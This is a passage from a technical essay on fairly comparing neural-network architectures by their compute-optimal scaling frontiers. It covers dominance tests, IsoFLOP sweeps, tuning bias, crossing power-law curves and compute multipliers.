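Davidson and Duclos also suggest finding the widest range over which the data rule out nondominance, instead of fixing the range in advance. They compare the ends of this range to the limits of a confidence interval. If the dominance is real, more data should widen the range. They distinguish this range from the one that matters for the decision, which depends on the purpose and not on the sample. A researcher comparing architectures might care about budgets from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOPs but have evidence of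 dominance only from 10^18 to 10^20.

### "Almost" dominance

In *Deep Dominance*, Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019) examined how strict dominance is by reanalysing 510 comparisons between language-processing networks. Each network had many scores, from runs with different random seeds and training settings. One network's scores dominate another's if its worst run is at least as good as the other's worst, its median run is at least as good as the other's median, and so on at every rank. The curves being compared run from each network's worst score to its best, rather than from small compute budgets to large ones.

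Only 5 of the 510 comparisons gave a significant result, and even those may not all show dominance. The comparisons used the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether a random run of one network will probably beat a random run of the other. This is true whenever one network dominates the other, but it can also be true when neither does.

Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues argued in *Models for the assessment of treatment improvement* (2016) that statistics can never establish full dominance, because tiny changes in the tails can create or destroy it. Davidson and Duclos deal with this by leaving out the tails. Dror and colleagues instead keep the whole range and tolerate small violations. They measure these with a violation ratio:

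violation ratio = squared gaps where A is worse, added up ÷ all squared gaps, added up.

The ratio is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A. Dror and colleagues call A better if the ratio is below 0.5, after allowing for sampling error. Their method named a winner in all 510 comparisons, but they note that it fails to name one only when the ratio is exactly 0.5, so this is little evidence that it picked the right winners. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) recommend a threshold of 0.2 in *deep-significance*. In their simulations, the method gave no more false positives than standard tests, and often fewer, but missed more real differences.

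The same ratio applies to compute curves. In the table above, R is ahead of T by 0.6 and 0.1 at the two smaller budgets and behind by 0.1 at the largest. The violation ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.03, so R almost dominates T under either threshold. Yet anyone with 10^20 FLOPs who discarded T for that reason would get the worse model. The ratio also depends on the scale, because it squares the gaps. When the gaps are measured in perplexity, the ratio falls to about 0.002, although R is still behind at the same budget.

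A large gap in one part of the score distribution can outweigh small, consistent gaps elsewhere. In one example, Dror and colleagues compare versions of a network that finds names in text, trained with and without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The version with dropout had the higher mean, median and maximum scores. But its worst run scored 0.01, compared with 0.55 for the worst run without dropout, and the method ranked the version without dropout higher, with a ratio of 0.03. Dror and colleagues defend this ranking by arguing that the dropout version's future performance is less certain. Their reasoning suits someone who can train the network only once, but it is a poor basis for choosing when someone can train several networks and keep the best.

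A single threshold may also give inconsistent orderings across pairs when there are more than two candidates. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the threshold by comparing each model's violations against all the others.

For compute curves, claiming dominance only over a restricted range is usually more useful than claiming it over the whole range and tolerating a small violation. In the example, R is better at 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs and T is better at 10^20. A reader can use that to choose an architecture at any of the three budgets, whereas a violation ratio of 0.03 doesn't show where R is worse.

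## How must the curves be made for the comparison to be fair?

Someone choosing an architecture usually cares about whole families, not single networks, because they can still pick the network's size once they know the budget. Comparing families by their learning curves can put the wrong family ahead. People may do it anyway because a learning curve takes only one training run, while a frontier takes many.

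### One network's curve is not the frontier

Wang and colleagues trained two existing language-model designs at all five of their compute budgets as baselines for new proposals. The two are Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OLMo3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In both, every fourth layer compares each token with all the earlier ones. The other layers use less compute because they keep a running summary of the text in Qwen3.5 and look back only 4,096 tokens in OLMo3. The table gives the lowest loss that each size of Qwen3.5 reached at each budget, with sizes in parameters.

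| Training compute | 93M | 202M | 407M | 736M | 1.21B | 1.79B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOPs | 3.474 | 3.480 | 3.583 | 3.734 | – | – |
| 3 × 10^18 FLOPs | 3.318 | 3.255 | 3.266 | 3.355 | 3.457 | 3.571 |
| 10^19 FLOPs | 3.212 | 3.085 | 3.035 | 3.060 | 3.116 | 3.184 |
| 3 × 10^19 FLOPs | 3.161 | 2.975 | 2.889 | 2.877 | 2.895 | 2.927 |
| 10^20 FLOPs | – | 2.902 | 2.783 | 2.729 | 2.713 | 2.723 |

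At 10^18 FLOPs, the 736M model's loss is 0.26 higher than the 93M model's. That budget is enough to train the larger model on only 194 million tokens, compared with 1.48 billion for the smaller one. At 10^19 FLOPs, the 736M model's loss is 0.15 lower. The frontier is the lowest loss in each row, and the model size that reaches it grows from 93 million to 1.21 billion parameters.

When each architecture is trained at its best model size, Qwen3.5 has a lower measured loss than OLMo3 at all five budgets, by 0.04 at 10^18 FLOPs and by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other four. Someone who trained only the 736M Qwen3.5 model at 10^18 FLOPs might conclude that Qwen3.5 is a poor design for small budgets, because that model's loss is 0.22 higher than OLMo3's best, which is 3.517 with 176 million parameters. But nobody with that budget would choose the 736M model. At 10^18 FLOPs, the smallest budget, a bad choice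 of size raises the loss by several times the difference between the two architectures.

### Three ways to build a frontier

*How to scale your HEP ML models* describes three standard methods, which it credits to the 2022 Chinchilla study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues.

The simplest method is to take the envelope of many runs. A researcher trains several sizes of network, each for several lengths of time, plots the final losses against compute and traces the lower edge. The edge depends on which sizes the researcher tried. If the smallest network is too big for the smallest budgets, the left end of the curve will be too high. The physicists' guide gives an example with small networks that classify particle collisions. Below a certain budget, one small network formed the whole edge, and no larger network did better. That part of the curve shows how one network learns and is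 weak evidence of how the family scales.

An IsoFLOP sweep, named for the equal number of FLOPs in each run, instead starts by fixing the budget C. The researcher picks several network sizes N and trains each on D = C/(6N) tokens, which uses up the budget. The plot of loss against size is roughly U-shaped, because networks that are too small can't make full use of the data and networks that are too large see too little of it. The bottom of the U is one point on the frontier, and repeating the sweep at other budgets gives the other points.

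Each row of the table above is an IsoFLOP sweep. A sweep should include model sizes on both sides of the minimum, or the true minimum may lie outside the range tested. At 10^18 FLOPs, the smallest Qwen3.5 model had the lowest measured loss, so from the measurements alone, an even smaller model might have done better. Wang and colleagues' fitted curve puts the minimum between the two smallest sizes.

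The third method is to fit a formula for the loss at every combination of size and data. The usual one is

L(N, D) = F + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where F is the floor, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher fits to all the runs at once. At a fixed budget, a larger N means a smaller D, so one term shrinks as the other grows. The loss is lowest where the two effects of a small change in N cancel:

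α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

Combining this with C = 6ND gives the frontier. The best network size grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), the best amount of data grows in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)), and the distance to the floor shrinks as a power of C with exponent αβ/(α+β). For example, if α and β are both 0.3, the frontier's exponent is 0.15, and with ten times the compute, the best network is about 3.2 times as large and trains on about 3.2 times as much data.

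A fitted surface uses every run, including those far from the frontier, and predicts the loss for sizes that nobody trained. But its accuracy depends on the formula. *How to scale your HEP ML models* includes a test on an artificial problem where networks learn to imitate another network's outputs with random noise added. No network can predict the noise, so the true floor is known to be exactly 0.01. All three methods agreed on how to divide compute between size and data, but the fitted surface estimated the floor at 0.011, 10 percent too high, and ran below the measured frontier for much of the range. A power law fitted only to the last part of the frontier gave 0.0101.

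Even that estimate was good only because the runs came very close to the floor. Further from it, the frontier was a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sign of where it would bend. The guide therefore recommends fitting the frontier directly instead of fitting the surface.

Wang and colleagues fit a surface anyway, but use a more flexible formula that raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power. Its predictions missed the lowest measured losses by about 0.1 percent on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 percent for the usual formula. At a loss of 3, an error of half a percent is 0.015, which is as much as half of Qwen3.5's lead at some budgets, so the choice of formula can matter in a close comparison.

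The formula matters most beyond the five budgets, where there are few measured losses. At 10^21 FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in the sweep, the fitted frontiers give almost the same loss, 2.471 for Qwen3.5 and 2.473 for OLMo3. Wang and colleagues also trained two models of each design beyond the sweep to check the fits. Both Qwen3.5 models did slightly better than predicted and both OLMo3 models slightly worse, by up to 0.5 percent. The fits therefore probably understate Qwen3.5's lead at large budgets.

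### Only the budget stays fixed

*How to scale your HEP ML models* sets out the comparison of families as a nested optimization. For a family A, the frontier is

L*_A(C) = the lowest L_A(size, data, shape, recipe) among all choices that cost at most C.

The better family at budget C is the one with the lower L*_A(C). The researcher finds the best recipe for each network and amount of data, then the best way to divide the budget between size and data, and only then compares the families. Everything except C can differ between them. (C can also stand for another resource, such as GPU-hours, and the ranking may then change.)

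This differs from the usual controlled experiment, which keeps as much as possible the same on both sides. Papers often compare architectures with equal numbers of parameters, or after equal numbers of tokens or training steps, but each of these extra constraints can favor one side. Suppose two designs both have 400 million parameters, but one does half as much arithmetic per token. If both train on the same number of tokens, that design uses only half the compute budget. With the other half, it could train on twice as many tokens or be a larger network. Matching parameters can instead favor a design that reuses the same parameters in several layers, because it does more arithmetic per parameter and so gets extra compute.

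Wang and colleagues require both designs to use the same training data source, validation texts and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). If the tokenizers differed, the loss per token would measure a different task for each design.

The training recipe is the hardest part to optimize, because the best settings change with the budget. For a network of 6.7 million parameters, the physicists found that the best learning rate and batch size both rose as the training data grew from 4 × 10^7 to 4 × 10^10 tokens. Reusing a recipe tuned at one budget would make the curve too high at the others and distort its slope. Borrowing a rule from another paper isn't safe either. Some studies have found that the best learning rate rises with the number of tokens and others that it falls, partly because they used different optimizers and tuning methods.

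Such distortions have affected estimates of how model size should grow with training compute, C. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so ten times more compute calls for a model 5.4 times larger. The Chinchilla study put the exponent at about 0.5, which makes the model 3.2 times larger. Later researchers traced the disagreement to differences in how the two studies counted parameters, warmups and schedules of the wrong length for small runs, and uneven tuning.

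Searching every setting for every network would take far too much compute. The physicists avoid this by scaling each layer's initial weights and learning rate so that the best overall learning rate hardly changes as the network gets wider. They also correct for a small remaining effect of depth. They can then search for the best learning rate and batch size on one small network, fit power laws to the results, and use those to predict the settings for all the larger networks.

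They repeat this search for each design they compare. One version of their network learned five tasks at once, and an otherwise identical version learned only one of the five. At the same batch size and amount of data, the five-task version's best learning rate was about twice as high. Its best batch size also grew with the amount of data, while the single-task version did about equally well over a wide range of batch sizes. Using the same learning rate and batch size for both could have put one at a disadvantage, even though the architectures are nearly the same.

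### A run reaches the frontier only at its end

Even if the network is the right size, the learning curve from a single run can touch the frontier only at its last point. Its earlier points lie above the frontier because a network partway through its learning-rate schedule is usually worse than one whose run was planned to end there.

*Budgeted Training* (Li, Yumer and Ramanan, 2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A ResNet-18 was trained for 200 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold halfway through, and reached 94.3 percent accuracy. Stopping this run at 100 epochs, before the cut could help, gave 87.5 percent, while fitting the whole schedule into 100 epochs gave 93.9 percent. The second half of the compute therefore adds less than half a point, although accuracy rises by almost seven points over the second half of the full run's learning curve.

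If this penalty were the same for every network, the curves would understate performance, but their order would be right. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty can vary a great deal. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, using 11 combinations of peak learning rate and batch size. The learning rate was constant for most of each run and decayed over the last fifth. Just before the decay, a run with a peak rate of 0.0008 ranked first and one with a peak rate of 0.003 ranked eighth, both with a batch of 4 million tokens. By the end, the run with the higher peak rate ranked first and the other ranked last.

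These were all settings of one architecture, so the result doesn't show that two architectures would swap places. But the decay lowered the loss by 0.09 to 0.18, generally more for runs with higher peak learning rates. That spread of 0.09 is about twice Qwen3.5's lead over OLMo3, so two architectures with different learning rates could easily change order in the last fifth of training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) saw this happen with optimizers, whose loss curves sometimes crossed more than once during the decay.

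Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found much less reordering in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*. They trained language models with different warmup lengths followed by a constant learning rate, and branched off a short decay from each run at five points in training. The warmup length that was best before the decay was still best after it in 22 of 30 cases, and about 91 percent of the pairs of warmup lengths kept their order. The experiment used one model of 100 million parameters and a single random seed.

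The two results are probably compatible. Topollai and Choromanska ranked runs only against others with the same peak learning rate, whereas Wang and colleagues' peak rates ranged from 0.0008 to 0.005. If the benefit of decay depends mainly on the peak rate, runs with the same peak should benefit about equally and mostly keep their order. Architecture comparisons are usually closer to Wang and colleagues' case, since each architecture should be trained with the learning rate that suits it best.

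Hernandez and Brown's plot of six image networks used learning curves from 90-epoch runs, so every point except the last on each curve comes from the middle of a schedule. This weakens their evidence about small budgets, but it may not undermine the comparison of ResNet-50 with VGG-11. ResNet-50's initial learning rate was ten times VGG-11's, so if the pattern in language models carries over, its early points understate its performance more than VGG-11's do. ResNet-50's lead would then be larger if each budget had a full schedule.

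### Getting several points from one run

Training a separate network from scratch for every point takes a lot of compute. A warmup–stable–decay schedule, like the one Wang and colleagues used, reduces the amount needed. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and decays at the end. The constant phase is the same however long the run will be, so a researcher can do it once, save copies of the network along the way and finish training each copy with its own decay phase. Each point then comes from the end of a complete schedule.

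Wang and colleagues decay the learning rate over the last 20 percent of training. Training one network at all five budgets separately takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs. If the runs share one phase at a constant learning rate, that phase takes 0.8 × 10^20 FLOPs and the five decays take about 0.29 × 10^20, roughly a quarter less in total.

The disadvantage is that all the budgets then share a peak learning rate, a batch size and a warmup, even though the best values depend on the length of the run. In one series of runs with a high peak learning rate, Topollai and Choromanska found that the best warmup they tested grew from 768 updates in a run of 8,000 updates to 30,000 in a run of 128,000. A careful researcher would therefore train several constant phases with different settings and use the best result at each budget, which reduces the saving.

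An older method raises and lowers the learning rate repeatedly within one run. Portes, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Benchmarking of Accuracy vs. Training Time with Cyclic Learning Rates*, tried this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. After 8 epochs of warmup, the learning rate decayed over 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and then 256 epochs, jumping back to its peak between decays. The accuracy at the end of each decay gave one point on the curve. The run took 512 epochs, whereas separate runs for the same six points would take 1,008.

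For the ordinary ResNet-50, the cyclic curve was on average within 0.1 percentage points of the separate runs. But it was about 0.4 points too low for networks trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, or with MixUp, which blends pairs of images. It had almost no error with BlurPool, which smooths the network's internal images before shrinking them. An error that affects only one side of a comparison can reverse a small difference, so cyclic curves shouldn't be used to choose between networks less than about half a point apart.

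Cyclic curves are more useful for large differences and for seeing how a difference changes with the budget. For example, BlurPool added about two points in short runs and nothing after 256 epochs, and the cyclic curves showed the same pattern as the separate runs. The method also depends on the details of the cycles, and it failed when they were all the same length. Li and colleagues had earlier found that schedules with restarts did worse than linear decay at every budget. Portes and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so it is unclear whether the method works for transformers.

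### Unequal tuning

Even with the right sizes and complete schedules, one architecture may have better settings than the other. Research on optimizers provides some of the best evidence of how much this matters. Many papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. Wen and colleagues suspected that these papers had tuned AdamW badly. Several of them used a recipe from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters.

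They then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, adjusting one setting at a time until nothing improved, for models of up to about 500 million parameters. They extrapolated the settings to a model with 1.2 billion. Measured by the tokens needed to reach the same loss, no alternative was more than 1.4 times faster than the tuned AdamW. For the largest model, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times.

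The same mistake in a comparison of architectures could produce a compute multiplier of 2 between two identical networks. Giving both sides the same settings doesn't solve this, because the best settings for each can be very different. For example, the best weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, was about 0.6 for Lion, another optimizer, and about 0.1 for AdamW. The best value of one setting can also depend on another. Topollai and Choromanska found that limiting the warmup to 1,000 updates could change which learning rate seemed best.

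Careful studies can still disagree about which optimizer is better. Another large benchmark in 2025, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon, a newer optimizer, while Wen and colleagues found Muon to be better. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Their runs used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the most thoroughly tuned runs in the other benchmark used 100,000 or fewer. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) concludes that the ranking changes with the scale, batch size, schedule and amount of tuning, and that no optimizer is the best replacement for AdamW in every setting.

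Wang and colleagues offer three levels of search for architectures. At each level, they compare a new design with a baseline whose settings they have already searched thoroughly. The totals below add up the five budgets, without any saving from shared constant phases. The total for Setting 3 assumes their example of four learning rates and four batch sizes.

| | What the new design takes from the baseline | Training runs | Total compute |
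|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | Model size, number of tokens, learning rate, batch size | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs |
| Setting 2 | Learning rate and batch size | 20 to 30 | 5.8 to 8.6 × 10^20 FLOPs |
| Setting 3 | Only a starting point for the search | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOPs |

A full search takes 64 to 96 times as much compute as Setting 1. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how different the new design is. Under Wang and colleagues' fitted law for Qwen3.5 at 10^19 FLOPs, a learning rate that is wrong by a factor of 2 raises the loss by only about 0.009, but one that is wrong by a factor of 4 raises it by about 0.04, which is most of Qwen3.5's lead over OLMo3 at that budget. Reusing the baseline's settings is therefore reasonable for a small change to a layer but risky for a very different design.

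The settings that take less compute to find favor the baseline, which has its best settings while the new design may not. A win for the new design is therefore convincing, but a loss is much harder to interpret, because a better learning rate might have reversed it. When researchers tune their own method and leave the baseline with old settings, as in many of the optimizer papers, the bias favors their method and makes a win unconvincing.

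These five budgets make up Phase I of Wang and colleagues' procedure. Phase II tests whether an improvement lasts by training models of about a billion parameters on 150 billion tokens, then on another 10 billion tokens of longer texts. The first stage uses 130 to 160 tokens per parameter, compared with 10 to 14 in the longest Phase I runs at that size. This increase made the Phase I predictions unreliable for tuning. The best learning rate for Qwen3.5 was 3.6 times the predicted one, although the predicted losses were still within 2 percent of the actual ones.

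Wang and colleagues used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs to search for Qwen3.5's Phase II recipe, roughly 11 times the compute of a single run. They then applied the same recipe to OLMo3 without tuning it, and OLMo3 also received about 16 percent less compute. They therefore look at how each model changed between stages and don't treat the Phase II scores as a comparison of the two architectures.

Like Hernandez and Brown's totals, a frontier leaves out the compute used to search for good settings. Tuning leaves less compute for the final run, so an architecture that does well with almost any settings may be a better choice than one with a slightly lower frontier that takes hundreds of runs to tune.

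### What to report

A reader can judge how fair a comparison is only if the researchers state:

- the range of budgets, and how they counted FLOPs for each architecture;
- the sizes and amounts of data they tried at each budget, and whether the best size was inside the range or at its edge;
- the learning-rate schedule, and whether every point comes from the end of a complete one;
- which settings they tuned for each architecture, over what range and with how many runs, and which settings one architecture took from the other;
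- whether the training data, tokenizer and test data were the same;
- how many runs with different random seeds there were at each point, and how much the results varied;
- the measured losses alongside any fitted curve, with the formula they used;
- the total compute they spent on tuning.

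## When do two curves cross, and what does the gap between them measure?

Whether one architecture family can dominate another at every budget depends on the shapes of their compute-optimal frontiers. Suppose both frontiers follow power laws with the same floor. At compute C, the first family's loss is A·C^(−a) above the floor and the second's is B·C^(−b), where all four constants are positive and b is greater than a. If we plot loss above the floor against compute on logarithmic axes, the second family's line is steeper, so we call the first family flat and the second steep.

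The lines meet where A·C^(−a) = B·C^(−b). Multiplying both sides by C^b and dividing by A gives C^(b−a) = B/A, so the crossing is at

C = (B/A)^(1/(b−a)).

The two curves cross at exactly one compute budget, where the steep family overtakes the flat one and stays ahead at every larger budget.

If two families share a loss floor, one can dominate the other at every positive budget only if their exponents are equal. Their lines are then parallel, and the family with the smaller constant has the lower loss at every budget. If the ratio of their losses above the floor grows with compute, the exponents differ, and the curves must cross at some smaller budget.

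That crossing may not occur in practice, because power laws fail at very small budgets. In the formula, loss rises without limit as compute approaches zero, but a model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8. So one family can lead another across the whole range of budgets where the law holds, with the lead growing throughout.

### A lead that ends outside the test

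In an invented example, training compute C is in units of 10^18 FLOPs. The flat family's loss above the floor is 1.00·C^(−0.05), and the steep family's is 1.20·C^(−0.07).

| Training compute | Flat family | Steep family |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOPs | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 10^19 FLOPs | 0.891 | 1.021 |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 0.794 | 0.869 |
| 10^21 FLOPs | 0.708 | 0.740 |
| 10^22 FLOPs | 0.631 | 0.630 |
| 10^24 FLOPs | 0.501 | 0.456 |

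The flat family is ahead throughout the range Wang and colleagues use, 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, so it is correct to say that it dominates over that range. But the curves cross at about 9,100 (1.20^50) times the bottom of the range, near 9 × 10^21 FLOPs, so the steep family is the better choice for a run of 10^24 FLOPs.

The lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.075 in the test, which is a sign that it may not last. Predicting where the curves cross is much harder, because the crossing depends on the small difference between the exponents. It would be at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs if that difference were 0.025 instead of 0.02, and at about 1.9 × 10^23 if it were 0.015. With the losses at 10^18 held fixed, either change moves the steep family's loss at 10^20 by only 0.02. An error of that size at the largest budget could therefore put the predicted crossing 6 times too low or 21 times too high.

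Few experiments can measure exponents precisely enough to predict reliably where two curves cross. In the lowest-compute setting of Wang and colleagues' procedure, the researcher estimates a floor, a constant and an exponent from just five losses. A slightly higher floor with a larger exponent can fit five points about as well as a lower floor with a smaller one, and the two fits may predict very different crossings.

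### When the floors differ

Two language-model families trained on the same text should have the same floor if the text's unpredictability is all that ultimately limits them. Gundlach and colleagues assume this, and when they fitted the floor separately for each of three families, they got about 1.9 every time. But a family could have a higher floor. For instance, a network that can use only the last 100 tokens will miss some clues however large it is.

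When the floors differ, the family with the lower floor has the lower loss at large enough compute, whatever the exponents. If the steep family has the lower floor, the curves still cross exactly once. If the flat family has it, they usually cross twice or not at all. With two crossings, the steep family is ahead between them, then falls behind because of its higher floor.

If the steep family's floor in the example is 0.01 higher, the first crossing moves from 9 × 10^21 to about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, and the flat family becomes better again only at about 10^56 FLOPs, far beyond any possible training run. If the steep family's floor is more than about 0.08 higher, the flat family dominates at every budget, even though the exponents differ. Two families with equal exponents can also cross once, if one has the smaller constant and the other the lower floor.

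### Different ceilings in reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found unequal limits of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems after first learning from text, and training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The paper compared training recipes rather than architectures, and measured compute in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) rather than FLOPs, but the curves cross for the same reasons.

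Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held out 1,000 of the problems and regularly tested what share of its attempts at them succeeded. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warmup, so a result from the middle of a run doesn't suffer from an unfinished decay. They fitted each curve with a sigmoid, which is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

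pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s).

Here M is the budget at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and s sets how sharply the curve rises. Far beyond M, the curve approaches its ceiling approximately as a power law, so unequal ceilings have the same effect as unequal floors.

The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A sigmoid fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Dropping the points before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but left the sigmoid's unchanged.

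In several comparisons, the setting that did better early on had the lower ceiling.

| Setting | Budget for half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version of their recipe | 2,542 GPU-hours | 0.610 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 GPU-hours | 0.645 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 10,909 GPU-hours | 0.645 |

According to the fitted formulas, the standard version makes 93 percent of its eventual gain in the first 10,000 GPU-hours, while the version with longer answers makes 44 percent. The two curves cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours if the model solves 40 percent of the problems before training, and at about 50,000 if it solves none.

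Three repeated runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of their average, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. The difference of 0.035 in the table is larger than that, but not by much, so it is probably real. They also extended the run that used longer answers, and it followed the higher curve they had predicted, which is better evidence.

Many other choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their final recipe, nearly all the versions ended with similar ceilings. Some effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the network's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but made little difference in the final one.

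One recommendation is to choose an architecture for a high ceiling first and for speed second. This makes sense for someone with a very large budget, but someone with 10,000 GPU-hours should put speed first in this case, because the standard version is well ahead at that budget.

### The compute multiplier

The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in loss at the same compute budget. The horizontal gap is the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute the weaker architecture needs to match the stronger one. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of the budget. If the weaker architecture reaches some loss with compute C and the stronger one reaches it with C/m(C), the multiplier at C is m(C).

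When the floors are equal and the steep family is the stronger one, solving for the compute at which it matches the flat family gives

m(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1−a/b).

If the exponents are equal, the power of C disappears and the multiplier is (A/B)^(1/a) at every budget. Otherwise it grows with compute.

When the exponents are small, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large compute multiplier. If both exponents are 0.05, a 5 percent difference in loss above the floor corresponds to 1.05^20, or about 2.7 times the compute. With a floor of 1.9 and a loss of 2.9, that difference is only 0.05, less than 2 percent of the total loss. A 1 percent error in the loss above the floor changes the multiplier by about 22 percent. If both exponents are 0.1, the same 5 percent difference corresponds to only 1.6 times the compute.

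In the invented example, the steep family needs 13.5 times as much compute to match the flat family's result at 10^18 FLOPs, and 3.6 times as much to match its result at 10^20. By 10^24 the steep family is ahead. It can match the flat family's result at that budget with 3.8 times less compute, while the flat family needs 6.6 times as much to match the steep family's result at 10^24. The multiplier depends on both the budget and the architecture that used it, so it means little unless researchers report both.

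The multiplier is infinite when the stronger family's loss is below the weaker family's floor, because no amount of compute would let the weaker family match that loss.

A multiplier can be read from measured points without fitting a power law. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 blog post, describes an experiment with public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Each multiplier was the older recipe's budget divided by the smallest budget at which the newer recipe's curve reached the same score. At 10^19 FLOPs, the multiplier was 3.7 for better model recipes, which included changes to architecture and optimizers, and 12 for better data.

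The post also describes a crossing that may not be real. A recipe called NeoX beat the older GPT-2 recipe at budgets from 10^17 to about 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, but did worse at 10^19. The scores came from fairly easy benchmark questions, and such scores are noisier than loss. When the experimenters compared loss on held-out text, NeoX was better, so they suspect that noise caused the reversal.

### A multiplier that grows

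Gundlach and colleagues measured how the multiplier changes with compute for the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The LSTM, the leading design for language models before the transformer, reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory.

The comparison used LSTMs with up to about 20 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, all trained on the same web text with the same tokenizer. For each architecture, short runs tested eight learning rates at each of 11 network sizes, and a rule was fitted for how the best rate changes with size. A floor of 1.9 was then subtracted from the losses, and a power law was fitted to each architecture's frontier.

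The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. These figures are from a revised version of the paper, and the original from November 2025 gave compute ratios of 6.3 and 26.

Under the fitted laws, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute roughly doubles the multiplier. The laws also imply that the curves cross near 10^13 FLOPs, below which the LSTM would be better. This crossing doesn't matter when choosing between the two designs, because it is far below the budgets in the fit and an H100 chip at its rated speed could do that much arithmetic in about a hundredth of a second.

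Later refinements to the transformer had much less effect on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four changes made since 2017, to the activation function, normalization, representation of word order, and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, and it needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern version to reach the same loss.

Reversing the changes one at a time gave separate multipliers that implied a total of 3.55 instead of 1.33. The proposed explanation is that an old component does worse in a modern network than in the network it was designed for. Multiplying the results of single-change experiments can therefore overstate the combined gain.

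Even the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would double the modern transformer's multiplier if it were real and lasted from 10^16 to 10^23 FLOPs. It is therefore safer to claim that the refinements have a nearly constant multiplier in the range tested than at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then combined their measurements with estimates from other papers to reconstruct the total gain in efficiency since the LSTM. They estimate a factor of about 3,360 at the training compute of the largest models in 2023. Two changes whose multipliers depend on scale account for a factor of about 1,300, or 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms. Everything else accounts for a factor of less than 3.

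The two changes are the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' rule for dividing compute between model size and data to the Chinchilla rule. The second changes the training recipe rather than the architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from a published formula instead of training new models. The multiplier for this second change first shrinks and then grows as compute increases, so it doesn't follow a single power law.

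### Why progress depends on the reference model

If the multiplier depends on the budget, the measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Suppose a company trains the same transformer design every year, each time with more compute. Its models become more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the multiplier over LSTMs grows with the budget, but they don't become more efficient relative to the company's own earlier design.

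Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers. In the original version of the paper, these models' multiplier over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year as budgets rise, while their multiplier over ordinary transformers stays at 2. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving on ImageNet is also a single value of such a function, measured at AlexNet's accuracy with AlexNet as the reference.

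Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, shows how much the measured efficiency gain can depend on compute. Using the figures from the original version, it gives a 21,400-fold gain at the compute of the largest models in 2025, which means that efficiency doubled about every 7 months. At a fixed 10^18 FLOPs, the gain is only 155-fold, or a doubling about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from the switch to transformers, so progress since then at a fixed budget would look slower still.

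*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models whether developers with small budgets can keep up with the largest ones, notes that raising the exponent in its model has the same effect as making compute grow faster. This is because C^(−b) equals (C^(b/a))^(−a). With Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, multiplying a transformer's compute by 10 has the same effect as multiplying an LSTM's by about 24.

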